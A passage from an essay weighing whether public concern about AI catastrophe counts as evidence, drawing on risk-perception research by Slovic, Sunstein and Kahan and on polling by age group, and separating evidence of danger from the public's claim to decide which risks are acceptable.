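The difference between public and expert opinion could reflect independent knowledge among the public, but people may instead be repeating particular experts. Journalists are more likely to interview a famous scientist who warns of extinction than to report a panel's median forecast, so public opinion may partly reflect which experts they choose to quote. In that case, for someone who already knows the range of expert views, public opinion is better evidence of how journalists choose sources than of how dangerous AI is.

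Public concern adds to expert evidence only if people know things that experts don't. This seems unlikely for questions such as whether engineers can detect an AI system that hides its aims. It is much more likely for questions about schools, workplaces and friendships, which experts themselves have to answer by asking people.

### Do ordinary people understand risk better than experts?

Some scholars have defended public fears by arguing that experts define risk too narrowly. Slovic argues that the high risk scores people gave nuclear power reflect a broader idea of risk than the experts have, one that includes control, fairness and the potential for catastrophe.

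Expected deaths are an incomplete measure of how bad a risk is. For example, a mine where 100 well-paid volunteers die every year has the same expected toll as a chemical plant with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 100,000 neighbours who get nothing from it. A person can understand this and still object more strongly to the plant. She may think it unfair to endanger people who gain nothing, or think that losing a whole city is worse than losing the same number of people in different places over many years. In the case of AI, some people would add that extinction would also prevent all future lives.

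But fairness and scale are reasons to care more about a disaster without making it more probable. Lack of control does make it more probable, but a competent expert has already included that in the estimate of deaths, so adding it again would count it twice. Controllability and perceived risk are also only very weakly linked in Slovic's own data, so it is doubtful that ordinary people give control as much weight as the theory suggests.

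The legal scholar Cass Sunstein drew nearly the opposite lesson from Slovic's work. In his review, *The Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2001) concluded that people make many mistakes about risk, so sensible policy "will follow statistical evidence, not ordinary people". *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) describes the mistake that matters most here. When an outcome arouses strong emotion, people concentrate on how bad it would be and give too little thought to how likely it is. After a plane crash, for instance, some people refuse to fly even though they admit that the danger is tiny.

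Sunstein argues that vivid fears make people much less sensitive to differences in probability than they should be. Someone who took probability seriously would, for example, pay about twice as much to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of a gruesome cancer as to remove a 1-in-200,000 risk. If vivid fears about AI have the same effect, people who picture robots killing everyone would be about as worried by a 0.1% chance as by a 10% chance, so their worry would be very weak evidence that the chance is high (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

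It probably wouldn't be exactly 1, because Sunstein accepts that large differences in probability often affect people. People who neglect probability can also worry too little, treating a small but real risk as if it didn't exist. This may apply to the voters who told Jain's pollsters that extinction was likely and then ranked AI below other issues, although most of them could have had other reasons.

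The argument that people neglect probability is weaker for AI catastrophe than for plane crashes, because people can only neglect a probability that is known. Airlines have accident statistics, but there is no record of past cases against which to check estimates of extinction risk, and the median estimates from superforecasters and AI experts differed by a factor of about eight. In a footnote, Sunstein grants that when people can't assign probabilities, they might do well to focus on the worst case. Under this approach, called the maximin rule, people choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

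Maximin doesn't clearly support the worried public, either. The worst outcome of developing AI may be extinction, but the worst outcome of stopping might also be extinction, from a pandemic that AI could have prevented. If the worst outcomes are equally bad, maximin doesn't favor either option, and people have to consider probabilities again, however rough.

Kahan, Slovic and two colleagues objected to Sunstein's whole approach. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), the dispute began with their critique of a later Sunstein book, which blamed public conflict over risk on quick, intuitive thinking and proposed giving more power to expert agencies insulated from politics. That critique, *Fear of Democracy* (2005), argued that the fears Sunstein calls irrational express people's cultural values. It concluded that experts who overrule those fears are replacing the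 public's idea of a good society with their own, as well as correcting errors of fact.

Kahan argues in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* that emotion can be a way of perceiving what one values, as grief is for someone who has lost a friend. Sunstein, by contrast, treats fear as a frequent source of error, and an economist might treat it as a by-product of weighing costs and benefits. If Kahan is right, a teacher who is repelled by the idea of AI marking her pupils' essays may be recognizing that she thinks children deserve a reader who cares about them, rather than miscalculating a risk to them.

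This is a good reason not to dismiss the teacher, and Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, argue that anyone with a real commitment to democracy must not dismiss people like her as merely irrational. But her values aren't evidence about whether AI will escape human control. If people feared AI only because of their values, they would fear it equally whether or not it was going to cause a catastrophe, so their fear would be no evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Kahan's defence is therefore a reason to give public opinion more weight in politics but to rely on it less as a source of facts.

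It is also hard to know how to respond to a stated fear that may not be the real objection. Suppose a man who resents the wealth of technology companies says that AI should be banned because it might kill everyone. If he would still want the ban even if he were convinced that it won't, his real objection is to inequality, and other people should be able to debate that objection directly. If he would change his mind, his factual belief matters and experts may reasonably challenge it. Kahan and colleagues see a possible advantage in leaving such matters to experts, since this could keep the law out of a divisive contest over whose culture it endorses.

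### Evidence about catastrophe

Much of this dispute comes from people using public opinion for different purposes. Public opinion is weak evidence of how likely an AI catastrophe is, because few people have relevant information that experts lack, many rely on the same sources, and how much they worry may not depend much on the actual probability.

Differences between age groups are another reason to be cautious about treating public concern as evidence that AI is dangerous. The probability of a catastrophe is the same for everyone, but since 2023 general concern has risen among adults under 30 and fallen among people aged 50 to 64. If both groups were responding only to that probability, at least one moved in the wrong direction. More likely, they were responding partly to other things, such as jobs.

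The rise in concern between 2022 and 2023 looks more like a reaction to evidence, since it occurred at every age. But a change across all ages at once usually has a common source, and the public's reaction adds little evidence for anyone who already knows about that source.

Agreement between young and old would be slightly more informative than agreement within one group, because the two groups use different media. Suppose the correlation is 0.1 between people of similar age and 0.05 between the young and the old. A large sample from one age group would be as informative as 10 independent people. A large sample split equally between the two groups would have an average correlation of 0.075, making it as informative as about 13. If there were no correlation between the groups, it would be as informative as 20.

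### Evidence about harm in people's own lives

People are much better witnesses to what AI does around them. A translator knows whether her clients have started sending her machine translations to correct, and how much they pay for it. She learns this from her own work rather than from an article everyone else has read, so reports from 1,000 people like her are far stronger evidence than reports from 10. Her evidence still adds something once we know what experts think, because economists who study translators depend on information from people like her.

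Differences between age groups can be useful as evidence because people of different ages see different things. Young people apply for junior jobs, and their pessimism about openings fits the payroll records. About half of them also told Pew that chatbots do more harm than good to people who use them for loneliness, while many older people weren't sure. Young adults use chatbots much more, so their answer probably deserves more weight, although many may have been describing other people's experiences or what they had read.

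People who witness a harm may be wrong about its cause. If a graduate has sent 200 applications without getting an interview, her testimony is strong evidence that the job market is bad. But she would have had much the same experience whether employers were using AI in place of junior staff or were just short of money, so her testimony is only weak evidence that AI is the cause.

First-hand experience is also much less useful for forecasts. The same graduate has no special knowledge of how many jobs will exist in 20 years.

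### Deciding which risks are acceptable

Public opinion also matters whether or not it is evidence of anything. If a company's product might kill people who never agreed to use it, those people have a claim to be consulted about whether the risk is acceptable. If a thousand of them got all their opinions from the same television programme, those opinions may provide only as much evidence as ten independent ones, but each person still has that claim.

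Experts can estimate a risk, but how much risk the country should accept depends on how people value safety, wealth, freedom and the lives of future generations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Estlund opposes rule by the most competent even though some people probably are better judges than others. He argues that nobody can identify the better judges beyond reasonable doubt, so anyone excluded from decisions would have a fair objection. Better judges of AI risk are hard to identify because participants' accuracy on short-term questions in the 2022 forecasting tournament hardly predicted their views on long-term risks.

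Sometimes the most relevant finding is that age groups agree. A similar majority of every age group told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, so a government that slowed it down would not obviously be favouring the young over the old. But Generation Z was far more opposed than the Silent Generation to letting AI select military targets. Part of that gap may come from different beliefs about how reliable the technology is, but part is probably a moral disagreement that no test of accuracy could settle.

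Young people could argue that their views should count for more, since they will live with the results for longer. Older people could reply that this is also true of climate change and public debt, yet everyone still has one vote on those issues. Polls can show how much the two groups disagree, but not which principle is fair.

Whether to count people who answer "not sure" should also depend on what the answers are used for. A pollster who wants to know what people have observed can leave them out, because they have reported nothing. Leaving them out of a decision about acceptable risk would be much harder to justify, because someone who has no idea how likely a disaster is can still object to a company taking that risk on their behalf.

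Her objection may still depend on facts. Someone who would accept a 1-in-30-million chance of extinction in return for better medicine might refuse a 1-in-50 chance, and the public has given both numbers as its median estimate for AI, depending on how researchers asked. Asking only whether the risk of AI is acceptable mixes people's values with whatever probability they have in mind. Pollsters could separate the two by asking whether people would accept the risk at several stated probabilities. Experts could then debate which probability is right without also deciding what the public should tolerate.
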